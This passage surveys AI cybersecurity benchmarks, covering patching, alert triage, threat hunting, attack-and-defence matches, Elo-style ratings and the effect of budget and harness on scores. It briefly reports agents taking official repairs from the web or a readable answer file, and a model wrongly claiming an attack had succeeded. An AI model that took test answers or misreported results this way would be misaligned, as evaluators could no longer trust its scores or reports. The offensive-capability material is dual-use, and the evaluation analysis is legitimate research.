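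MultiRetrieval came out ahead in the automatic checks but slightly behind in the expert review. Some rejected patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover, such as producing the wrong colours at the edges of an image. The two most accurate of the contest's top three systems did better, but 16–21% of their patches were still wrong.

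The teams' systems also found 25 zero-days and patched 12 of them.

### Current patching benchmarks

In SEC-bench, agents try to repair 300 known flaws in C and C++ software, and a patch passes if the original crash no longer occurs. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 22.3% as the best patching score. By September, Shen and colleagues had measured 97.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The two set-ups may differ, but SEC-bench is now close to saturation.

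Memorisation may account for part of that score. Across three agents, an average of 25% of the patches closely resembled the developers' published ones. When the same models saw only the faulty code and its immediate surroundings, the figure was 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a harness gives the model more context, which helps it reproduce code it has memorised. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that can read the whole project is better at finding the right repair, and some flaws have only one obvious repair.

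Shen and colleagues built a replacement, PatchBench, with 213 tasks. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. They also chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. To test each patch, they generate many variants of the crashing input. They also generate harmless inputs, on which the patched program must behave as it would with a manually checked repair. The patch must also pass the project's own tests.

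| Model and harness | Stops the original crash | Stops all the variants | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenHands | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The stricter checks lower the scores and can also widen the gap between models. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 differ by two points on the original crash but by 16 points on the full test. Team Atlanta's winning system from the AI Cyber Challenge, rerun with newer models and four times the usual budget, passed every check on 48.4% of tasks.

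PatchBench could be too strict, because a sound patch might handle an unusual input differently from the reference repair. However, Le and colleagues found a similar gap by another method. They collected 112 flaws and checked patches with the tests that the original developers had written for their repairs. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Those tests can also reject correct patches. One failed because the agent had edited the same test file as the developers, which stopped the new test from being installed.

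The set-up can also reveal the answer. Le and colleagues saw agents find the official repair on the web, in the project's saved history, and in an answer file that the harness had left readable.

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) extends this kind of test to 1,000 flaws, mainly in Python, Go and JavaScript. It checks each patch for security and normal function, and compares it with the developers' own. The comparison score needs careful interpretation, because Shen and colleagues treat a very close match as a sign of memorisation.

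### False alarms and what to publish

Suppose the manufacturer's computers record 100,000 events in a day and ten of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.01% of harmless events.

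Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of events correctly, compared with 99% for this detector.

A benchmark should therefore publish recall (the share of attacks the system catches) and the false-alarm rate. It should also publish precision (the share of alarms that are real), but precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If 18% of the events were malicious, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be real. With recall and the false-alarm rate, a company can work out how many false alarms to expect on its own network.

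*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after detection, when someone has to decide which alerts deserve attention. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, has 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, including 225 caused by an attack. The agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding logs, and either closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. Agents organised in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%. It uses a second agent to challenge each proposed decision and a third to judge the dispute.

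The published rates imply that AIDA passed on about 218 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. In a company where ten of 10,000 alerts were real, the same error rates would produce about ten true alarms and 117 false ones, so precision would fall to about 8%. That could still be useful, since an analyst would have about 127 alerts to read instead of 10,000.

ALERT-BENCH also has a shortcut, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those rules and closed the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. It would probably miss the two most important alerts, which are about the attacker gaining administrator rights. The agents see one alert at a time, so they can't easily discover the shortcut. However, Tsegai and colleagues designed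 AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts, so it needs a test on a different attack.

### Hunting through raw logs

Threat hunting is harder because the agent has no alert to start from. Chona and colleagues give it a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and ask for the exact time of every malicious event. They built the data from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, shifting the times and changing the names. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every type of attack activity, and none did. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that no model passed in a larger trial of 11 models and more than 880 runs.

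The 3.8% is the average share of malicious records that the model flagged, not the share of attacks it detected. If an intrusion leaves 200 malicious records and the model flags eight, its recall is 4%, but an analyst who reads those eight will know about the intrusion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on five of the 13 types of activity, so the low average probably comes partly from types that generate very many records. A more useful score would measure how many intrusions the model detected, how soon it detected them, and how many false flags it raised.

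The passing mark also depends only on recall, so a model that flagged every record would meet it. Chona and colleagues derived the correct answers from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious events in a standard format. A conventional program that ran the same rules might do very well, so the test shows whether a model can find these events unaided, but not what it would add to the tools a company already has.

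*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues) measures how well agents can improve those tools. The agent reads reports about attackers and writes detection rules, which the benchmark tests on simulated attacks against Linux machines and cloud systems.

### Investigating and containing an incident

Some investigation tests use multiple-choice questions. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) does this for both malware analysis and threat reports, as SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critique by a security vendor, points out. The questions supply the evidence and the possible answers, but choosing that evidence and working out the possible answers is a large part of an investigator's job.

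Splunk's Boss of the SOC, a public contest, comes closer to real work. Participants search a fictional company's logs to answer questions about two attacks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the 31 scored questions from the first edition, along with search tools, then repeated the test without the tools or logs.

| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from the questions alone |
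|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

If a model can earn half the points without seeing any evidence, its training data probably included the answers, since the contest dates from 2017. The first three models have almost equal scores on the full test, but Terra apparently had to get much more of its score from the logs. A control run without the evidence is easy to do, and every public investigation test should include one.

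A benchmark can also score written reports. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents investigate a compromised cyber range and write incident reports, which an AI judge compares with a list of checkpoints. A plausible guess could earn credit unless the judge also requires the log entry that supports it.

A test of containment has to measure what happens when the agent cuts off a server, not just whether its report recommends doing so. Suppose an intruder at the manufacturer has stolen an accountant's password and installed a hidden program on the backup server. If the agent only resets the password, the intruder can still get back in through the program. A basic test could plant several such footholds, let the agent act, and then check which footholds and which ordinary services still work. A harder test would need an attacker who reacts to the agent's defences and a scoring penalty for downtime.

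### CyberStrike

Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests attack, defence and investigation under one strict rule. Turing's research lab builds benchmarks and training sets, and the announcement invites readers to request samples. Turing may therefore benefit if developers conclude their models need more training.

CyberStrike has 120 defensive tasks, 68 offensive ones and 12 in digital forensics and incident response. A defensive patch must block the attacks in a hidden test without breaking legitimate use. An attack must work again after the system is reset with new secrets. A forensic report must link its conclusions to evidence and may also have to include a timeline or working detection rules. A run that misses any requirement scores zero. Turing ran each model three times on every task with the same harness.

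| Model | All tasks | Defensive | Offensive | Forensic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 33% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.8% | 16% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 11.8% | 15% | 5% | 17% |

Turing also tested two Gemini models, but they refused so many offensive tasks that their scores cover a much smaller set. Seventy-two of the 200 tasks were not solved by any model.

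The strict rule denies credit when a model wrongly reports success. In one offensive task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success because the server had responded normally to all 14 steps of its attack, but the attack had not produced the protected file. However, CyberStrike, like ExploitGym, also gives no credit for nearly completing a task. GPT-5.5 Cyber repeatedly passed more than 95% of the checks on one defensive task but failed each time because a login cookie lacked two recommended security settings. Whether those attempts should score zero depends on whether an attacker could exploit the missing settings.

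The forensic scores are especially uncertain because they come from only 36 attempts, three at each of twelve tasks. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by eight successes to five.

### Is AI weaker at defence than at attack?

According to a statement promoting the threat-hunting benchmark, published by SecurityBrief, defence is "fundamentally harder than offense" and the work of Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, reaches 95% accuracy. Simbian sells a remedy for the weakness the benchmark measures. The 3.8% score on threat hunting is hard to compare with the scores of nearly 100% on many attack puzzles, because a puzzle requires finding one flag in a small target, while the threat-hunting test requires finding every malicious record among about 100,000. The models in that test are also older than the ones with the best attack scores.

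Tests that use one harness for both roles show no consistent gap between attack and defence. On CyberStrike, two of the four models did better at defence, one did better at attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well at both. In Kassianik and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on Cybench's attack puzzles and 93.9% on the log investigation, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% and 81.0%. Refusals can distort such comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench when it refused most of the tasks, and 87.2% in a later run after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. None of these tests shows that its attack and defence tasks were equally difficult, so the lack of a consistent gap doesn't establish that models are equally good at both.

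Some of the gap between attack and defence scores would remain even in a perfectly matched test, because the jobs differ. Suppose a server has five flaws, and a model can exploit or repair any one of them 80% of the time. It would succeed as an attacker more than 99.9% of the time, because it needs to exploit only one flaw, but as a defender only about 33% of the time, because it has to repair all five. This difference matters to the manufacturer, but it doesn't mean that the model is worse at repairing a flaw than at exploiting one.

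The best evidence of a real weakness in skill comes from the records of how agents worked on ALERT-BENCH. When their searches found nothing, agents using four of the five standard designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. An attacker gets clearer feedback, for example when a login fails. Asking agents to review their own decisions made the results worse. One design corrected 16 errors but introduced 79. AIDA used the same underlying model and avoided most of these misses, so at least part of the weakness came from the harness.

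A fairer comparison would test the same model on the same flaws, both as attacker and as defender. *BountyBench* (2025) comes close, with tasks to find, exploit and patch flaws in 25 real systems. Its agents were good at exploiting and patching flaws but struggled to find unknown ones. CyberGym-E2E showed a similar drop when agents had to find a flaw before repairing it. In both benchmarks the difficult part was finding flaws, which both attackers and defenders must do.

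## What changes when the opponent adapts?

A static test measures how well an attacker performs against a particular target. With an active defender, the score also depends on how good that defender is. An attacker that wins 60% of its runs against a careless defender may be weaker than one that wins 30% against a careful defender.

When a defender adapts, a tactic can lose its value during a run or between runs. At the manufacturer, an intruder might log in with an accountant's stolen password. On a static range, the password works until the run ends. A defender who notices the login can reset the password, and the intruder then needs another way in. After the incident, the defender might add a second login step for every account, which would make stolen passwords much less useful in the next attack.

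Alias Robotics has taken part in three experiments in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. The company also makes one of the defending models, which gives it an interest in some of the results.

### When a patch counts as a defence

*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. The test consisted of 23 matches on Battlegrounds, a contest platform from the training company Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had administrator access from the start, while the attackers had only their target's address.

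The researchers compared the attackers' success rate with the defenders' under three definitions of defence:

| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded | Rate | p-value against the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | Not applicable |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Defence: the same, with the service fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
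| Defence: the same, and no intruder gets in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-values, from Fisher's exact test, are the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. By the usual 5% standard, the defenders had a clear advantage only when a repair counted regardless of what happened to the service. Of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw, 14 failed to keep their service fully available. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings.

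With full availability required, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between attack and defence runs from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two were equally easy. In a shorter version of the study, Balassone and colleagues write that their results "directly contradict" claims that AI favours attackers, which is too strong for such a wide interval.

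The significance test also treats the 46 teams as independent, although the two teams in a match faced the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams repaired a flaw or neither did. A match-by-match comparison of repairs and break-ins in the published results gives a p-value of about 0.03. The defenders' lead in repairing flaws is therefore still statistically significant, though the evidence for it is a little weaker.

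Whether a team meets the strictest definition depends heavily on the opponent. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven teams met all three conditions. The other 26 kept intruders out but did not also repair a flaw and keep the service fully available. Some of them may have been safe only because the attacker ran out of time, and a faster attacker could have beaten the same defences.

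The contest's scores mostly reflected availability. Twelve matches ended in draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. In one match, neither team broke in or repaired anything, and one won 40–0 because its service was available more often. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the rates do not describe fully autonomous work. Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches under the same conditions.

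### The same attack with and without a defender

A more direct way to measure a defender's effect is to add one while keeping the network and the attacker the same. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) did this on four simulated networks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. Two came from MHBench, an open-source platform, where each run lasted an hour. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and business exercises. Its Enterprise range simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. Its Military range simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines between them.

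On the two commercial ranges, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrator passwords. The defending model was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that organisations can run on their own computers.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | None | None |
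| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | None | None |
| Enterprise | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Military | 16 machines in about 48 h, over several sessions | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

The MHBench results in the table are for defences that covered every machine. A defender guarding a single machine achieved much less. On the smaller network the attacker still took four of the six flags, because it could get in through a second, identical web server. On the larger network it took between 18 and 21, depending on which machine had the defender. The highest figure is one more than the attacker took with no defender at all, but most of these results come from single runs, so a difference that small may be chance.

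The perfect score for defending the 30-machine network overstates the defenders' success, because it counted only captured flags and they blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable.

On the Enterprise range, the defender appears to have cut the attacker's gains from 11 machines to six. However, an earlier undefended session had also reached only six, partly because some workstations crashed. The attack took nearly three times as long with Opus 4.6 defending, but the attacker had already stolen the password data for the whole Windows domain by about four and a half hours into the exercise. The measured delay therefore depends on whether the attack is timed to that theft or to the end of the run.

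The comparison on the Military range has a similar problem. The undefended attacker took about 48 hours in total and reached only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The defended run lasted under seven hours, so three machines is a fairer baseline than the full undefended run's 16. The Opus defender probably still helped, because it removed old malicious software, tightened the outer firewalls and later blocked the attacker.

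The alias2-mini defender on the same range probably contributed very little. It put firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the range already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Without a record of what the defender did, the result would look as good as Opus 4.6's.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders benefit from the same advances in models. Shared advances would prevent saturation only if both sides improved at a similar rate. Even then, the attacker's success rate would stay flat as its ability rose, so the test would not measure its progress.

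### Five imitated threat groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) used the same two commercial ranges to test whether AI agents could imitate five known hacking groups, three Russian (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one Chinese (APT41) and one North Korean (Lazarus). The researchers wrote instructions for each group from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Opus 4.6 played every attacker, and either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended with a 30-minute head start. Each combination of group, range and defender had one run, making 20 in total, and the attacker had about five and a half hours in each.

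The table gives the number of machines on which the attacker gained full control:

| Imitated group | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten Enterprise runs as successful attacks and all ten Military runs as successful defences or stalemates. They conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, regardless of which group attacked or which model defended.

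That split is somewhat inconsistent. APT44 took two machines in one Enterprise run, which counted as a successful attack, and two in one Military run, which counted as a defence. The researchers explain that in the Military run the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended. The Enterprise result seems not to fit their written definition, under which an attacker with only two machines succeeds if it gains control of the domain. In that run, the defender confined APT44 to the two firewalls.

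The Enterprise range also had preset passwords on important equipment, while the Military range had strong ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dividing a network into isolated parts from the effect of strong passwords. The experiment also had no runs of the same length without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers on the Military range had begun repeating the same scans. But in the earlier experiment, the attacker took that range after about 48 hours when there was no defender.

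The choice of defender affected how much damage the attacker did. On the Enterprise range, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Every group the attacker imitated did better against alias2-mini, the smaller model.

The same runs also show why learning between matches matters. In eight of the ten Enterprise runs, the attacker used a preset password to take over the defenders' tool for managing the company's machines. A security team that had reviewed the first attack would have changed that password before the second. The defenders' instructions contained no lessons from earlier runs, so the tactic kept working.

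### What to record besides the winner

Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action until the defender first recognises it. Averages can mislead because they leave out runs in which the defender never notices the attack. The defender detected the attacker in seven of the ten Enterprise runs with imitated groups, after an average of about 55 minutes, and never detected it in the other three. It would be clearer to report that the defender noticed the attacker within an hour in five of the ten runs.

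Early detection does not guarantee a good outcome. The fastest defender noticed APT28 after eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines, including its own. Testers therefore also need to measure time to containment, the time until the attacker can no longer make progress. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker on the Military range after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. It was the only one of the four defenders on the commercial ranges to contain the attacker.

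Tests should measure downtime separately, especially given the perfect score on the 30-machine network. A test could simulate employees logging in, sending email and opening files throughout the attack, and report the share of these actions that fail. At the manufacturer, a defender that lost one laptop while email kept working might have done better than one that saved every laptop by cutting off the whole office for a day. The right trade-off depends on the organisation, so testers should publish downtime and the attacker's gains as separate figures.

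An attacker's noise is the number of traces its actions leave, such as failed logins and security alerts. The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were told to be stealthy but made thousands of login attempts, 6,192 of them in one Enterprise run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this noise probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were. The defenders also knew that an attack was coming. Runs with no attacker would show how often defenders that expect an attack raise false alarms or disrupt ordinary work.

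A fixed network rarely shows how well either side recovers from a setback. In the Enterprise run where Opus 4.6 defended, it changed the passwords for the whole domain. The attacker then found one of the new passwords in the defender's monitoring records and continued. On the Military range, the attacker spent about six hours trying to get around a block and failed. Testers could record the time between each successful countermeasure and the attacker's next real progress, if any.

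Defenders need the same measurement. In one Enterprise run, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine at hour four while trying to secure it, and never got back in. This left the range without a defender, although the attacker had not caused the lockout.

### Two attackers and two defenders

Suppose two attackers each face two defenders many times, with these success rates:

| | Against defender 1 | Against defender 2 | Mean | Worst case |
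|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker B | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

A test with only defender 1 would rank A first. Averaging over both defenders puts B slightly ahead, and judging each attacker by its worst result puts B far ahead. All three rankings are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

The mean is useful if the mix of defenders in the test resembles the mix in the world. If more than 60% of real organisations defended themselves like defender 1, A would succeed more often overall. Benchmark designers therefore need to justify their choice of opponent pool (the set of opponents that every system faces), just as they need to justify the weights in an average over target layers.

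The worst case is more useful when a defender can choose its approach. Defender 2 does better against both attackers, so a sensible organisation would choose Defender 2's approach, and an attacker that expected this would choose B. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can improve its result by changing only its own choice. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues suggest letting AI attackers and defenders play repeatedly until they approach an equilibrium, but they have not tried it and warn that it could take a very long time.

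A worst-case result also depends partly on chance. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of winning any run against each of ten defenders, and testers run each pairing ten times. The lowest of the ten measured success rates would average about 26%, because the attacker is likely to be unlucky against at least one defender. Testers could reduce this problem by using one set of runs to identify the hardest defender and a new set to measure the success rate against it.

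### Ratings and circular results

With dozens of systems, testers may not be able to run every pairing. Rating methods such as Elo, best known from chess, are meant to summarise the results with one number per player. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives Elo's prediction of a player's chance of winning as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the player's rating minus its opponent's. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and a player rated 1 point higher than its opponent has about a 73% chance. Elo then adjusts the ratings to bring the predictions closer to the results.

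Elo can compare systems that have never met, but only by assuming that the same ranking holds against every opponent. This assumption fails in the example above. If every pairing is equally common, the best-fitting ratings put B slightly ahead of A and predict that B will beat defender 1 about 72% of the time and A about 68%. B actually wins 60% of the time and A 80%, so Elo would lead a company with defences like defender 1's to worry more about the less dangerous attacker. If nine matches in ten were against defender 1, A would win 74% overall and B 59%, and Elo would put A first.

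Elo fails completely when results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three teams compete in attack-and-defence contests. The first attacks websites well but neglects its network, the second attacks accounts but neglects its website, and the third attacks networks but neglects its accounts. If the first beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often, Elo gives all three teams the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match.

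*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that Elo still settles on a set of ratings when results are circular, but the ratings depend on who plays whom. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of one player can also distort the ratings. If two copies of the second team joined the contest and everyone played everyone, the first team's average would rise from 50% to 60% and the third team's would fall to 40%, even though neither team had changed.

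Security tests run a serious risk of including near-copies of the same opponent, because many agents run on the same few models. The five attackers imitating threat groups, for example, all used Opus 4.6 and began with the same scanning and password guessing. They differed only after getting far into the network, so on the Military range they were close to one opponent tested five times.

More elaborate ratings can represent circular results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) adds numbers to each player's Elo rating to describe how its style interacts with others, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) discusses a system that gives each player separate scores for skill and consistency. These predict individual matches better, but they don't produce a single ranking, and estimating the extra numbers requires more matches. For a small pool, it would be simpler to publish the full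 table of results, with separate ratings for attack and defence if anyone needs a summary.

Nobody yet knows how often contests between AI security agents are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites circular results in complex video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, so they would not be surprising among security agents. CAIBench's results can't reveal a circle of three, because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues matched GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 against alias1 but not against each other. Ties also made up 40–50% of the results, which left fewer decisive matches to learn from.

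### Keeping an adaptive test comparable

A fixed defender makes results easier to compare, but developers can gradually tune their attackers to its behaviour. In the Enterprise runs, an attacker that had learned only to try the management tool's preset password would have done well against most of the defenders. Even if the defender responds to each action, a benchmark with a known set of responses eventually becomes a more complicated static test.

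Replacing the defender every few months avoids this problem but means scores can't be compared over time. If the best attacker wins 60% of its runs against both the 2026 and 2027 defenders, its ability may not have changed, or both sides may have become much better.

Using both kinds of opponent would show which explanation is right. Suppose the suite has a frozen set of reference defenders and a rotating set of current ones. The best attacker scores 60% against each set in 2026. In 2027, its successor scores 90% against the frozen set and 60% against the rotating set. This would mean that attackers have improved and current defenders have roughly kept pace. If the score against the rotating set had also risen to 90%, defenders would have fallen behind.

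To freeze an opponent, testers must save the model, harness, instructions and network together, since a change to any of them could change the opponent's behaviour. An open-weight model is safer than one available only through its developer, who could withdraw it. The closure of Battlegrounds shows how a test can disappear when its organisers depend on someone else's platform. It would also help to keep some reference opponents private so that developers could not practise against them.

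Even a private frozen set will eventually become too easy. Before retiring it, testers could run the same attackers against the old and new sets to see how scores on the two relate. The comparison would be approximate, because an attacker may suit one set better than the other, but it would preserve more of the record of past scores than starting again.

The rotating set should include defenders with different approaches, and they should be able to study records of earlier matches. A tactic that depends on surprise would then lose value after its first success, as it does against a competent security team. The attackers should have the same chance to learn. Testers would need to fix how much each side could see and how long it had to prepare, or a better-informed defender might look like a more capable one.

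Human teams cost too much for routine testing but could join once or twice a year. Their matches would help answer the question that Zero Energy left open by having no security team. Each team should defend against several AI attackers in random order, without knowing which is which, and the same attackers should then face the AI defenders. If an attacker regularly escaped the human teams but not the AI defenders, its scores against the AI defenders would be a poor guide to its danger, and the pool would need defenders that were no better at containing it than the human teams.

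## How much do budget, tooling and small samples change a score?

Even on a static test, a model's score can vary widely with its budget and harness. If the model is run only a few times, the score also depends on chance.

### What a larger budget buys

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, compares seven models at several token budgets. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires no technical skill from the operator, improved performance by up to 59%. That figure appears to be a proportional gain in completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later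 reported for it.

The last steps are very expensive because the number of steps completed rises only with the logarithm of tokens used. At 5.8 extra steps per tenfold increase in tokens, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 70 billion tokens, costing almost $60,000, to complete all 32 steps, though the rule may not hold that far. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range within 100 million tokens two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so waiting for a better model was much cheaper than buying more tokens.

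Later results qualify the claim that there is no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that two of five models had levelled off on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. The paper counts a model as levelled off if its score grows by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run would have exceeded that threshold, so neither model's score can have risen after 50 million tokens.

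Separate puzzles show a similar effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that extra budget rarely helped older models because they lost track of their work and recovered badly from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

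AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a low token limit hides success on the hardest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose roughly with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task sixty times as long needed about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore have produced no complete attack, although they use as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

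A higher score from a larger budget does not always reflect more skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption methods. When the testers raised Claude Mythos 5's time limit from 2 hours to 16, it solved 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42, mainly because it had time to finish building and running its attacks. On the second tier, it broke nine more full-strength methods, mostly by exploiting programming mistakes in the software rather than weaknesses in the methods themselves.

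A larger budget may also help less in defence. Kassianik and colleagues took completed runs and calculated what each would have scored if the testers had stopped it at a lower cost. A larger budget raised success on Cybench's attack puzzles but did not meaningfully improve results on the log investigation. The best models already scored above 90% there, which left little room to improve. Another possible reason, according to AISI, is that computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, and attackers usually get clearer feedback than investigators.

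### How much depends on the harness

Some early security scores were low mainly because of the harness. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, collected three examples for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation:

| Test | First published score | Score with a better harness |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% |
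| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% |
| InterCode-CTF, with GPT-4o | 40% | 92% |

Meta published the first two low scores, and Google's Project Zero raised them with simple changes to the agent. The third improvement took five weeks of work. Petrov and Volkov chose these cases because the scores had risen, so the table shows that a first score can be far too low but not how often this happens.

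To test whether outsiders could find such improvements, Palisade then opened the AI vs Humans contest to anyone with an agent and offered $7,500 in prizes. It had chosen puzzles that it expected its own React&Plan agent to solve about half the time, but React&Plan solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven agents solved 19. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, while another entrant reached the same score after 17 hours. The puzzles were too easy to show whether the extra time had made CAI's harness better. None of the nine security start-ups that Palisade invited accepted, so an open contest can also miss some of the best harnesses.

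Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 puzzles in the first contest but only 5 of 62 in the second, Cyber Apocalypse. About two thirds of the challenges in the second contest required interacting with other machines, which the agent's designers had not built it to do. The missing tooling doesn't fully explain the low score, because the agent also failed most of the roughly 20 challenges that didn't require it.

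Newer evidence comes mostly from programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. On another benchmark, one model's score varied by almost 48 percentage points. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a finding that the harness can matter more than the model and can reverse how models rank. On security, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside groups have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal greater abilities than pre-release tests had measured.

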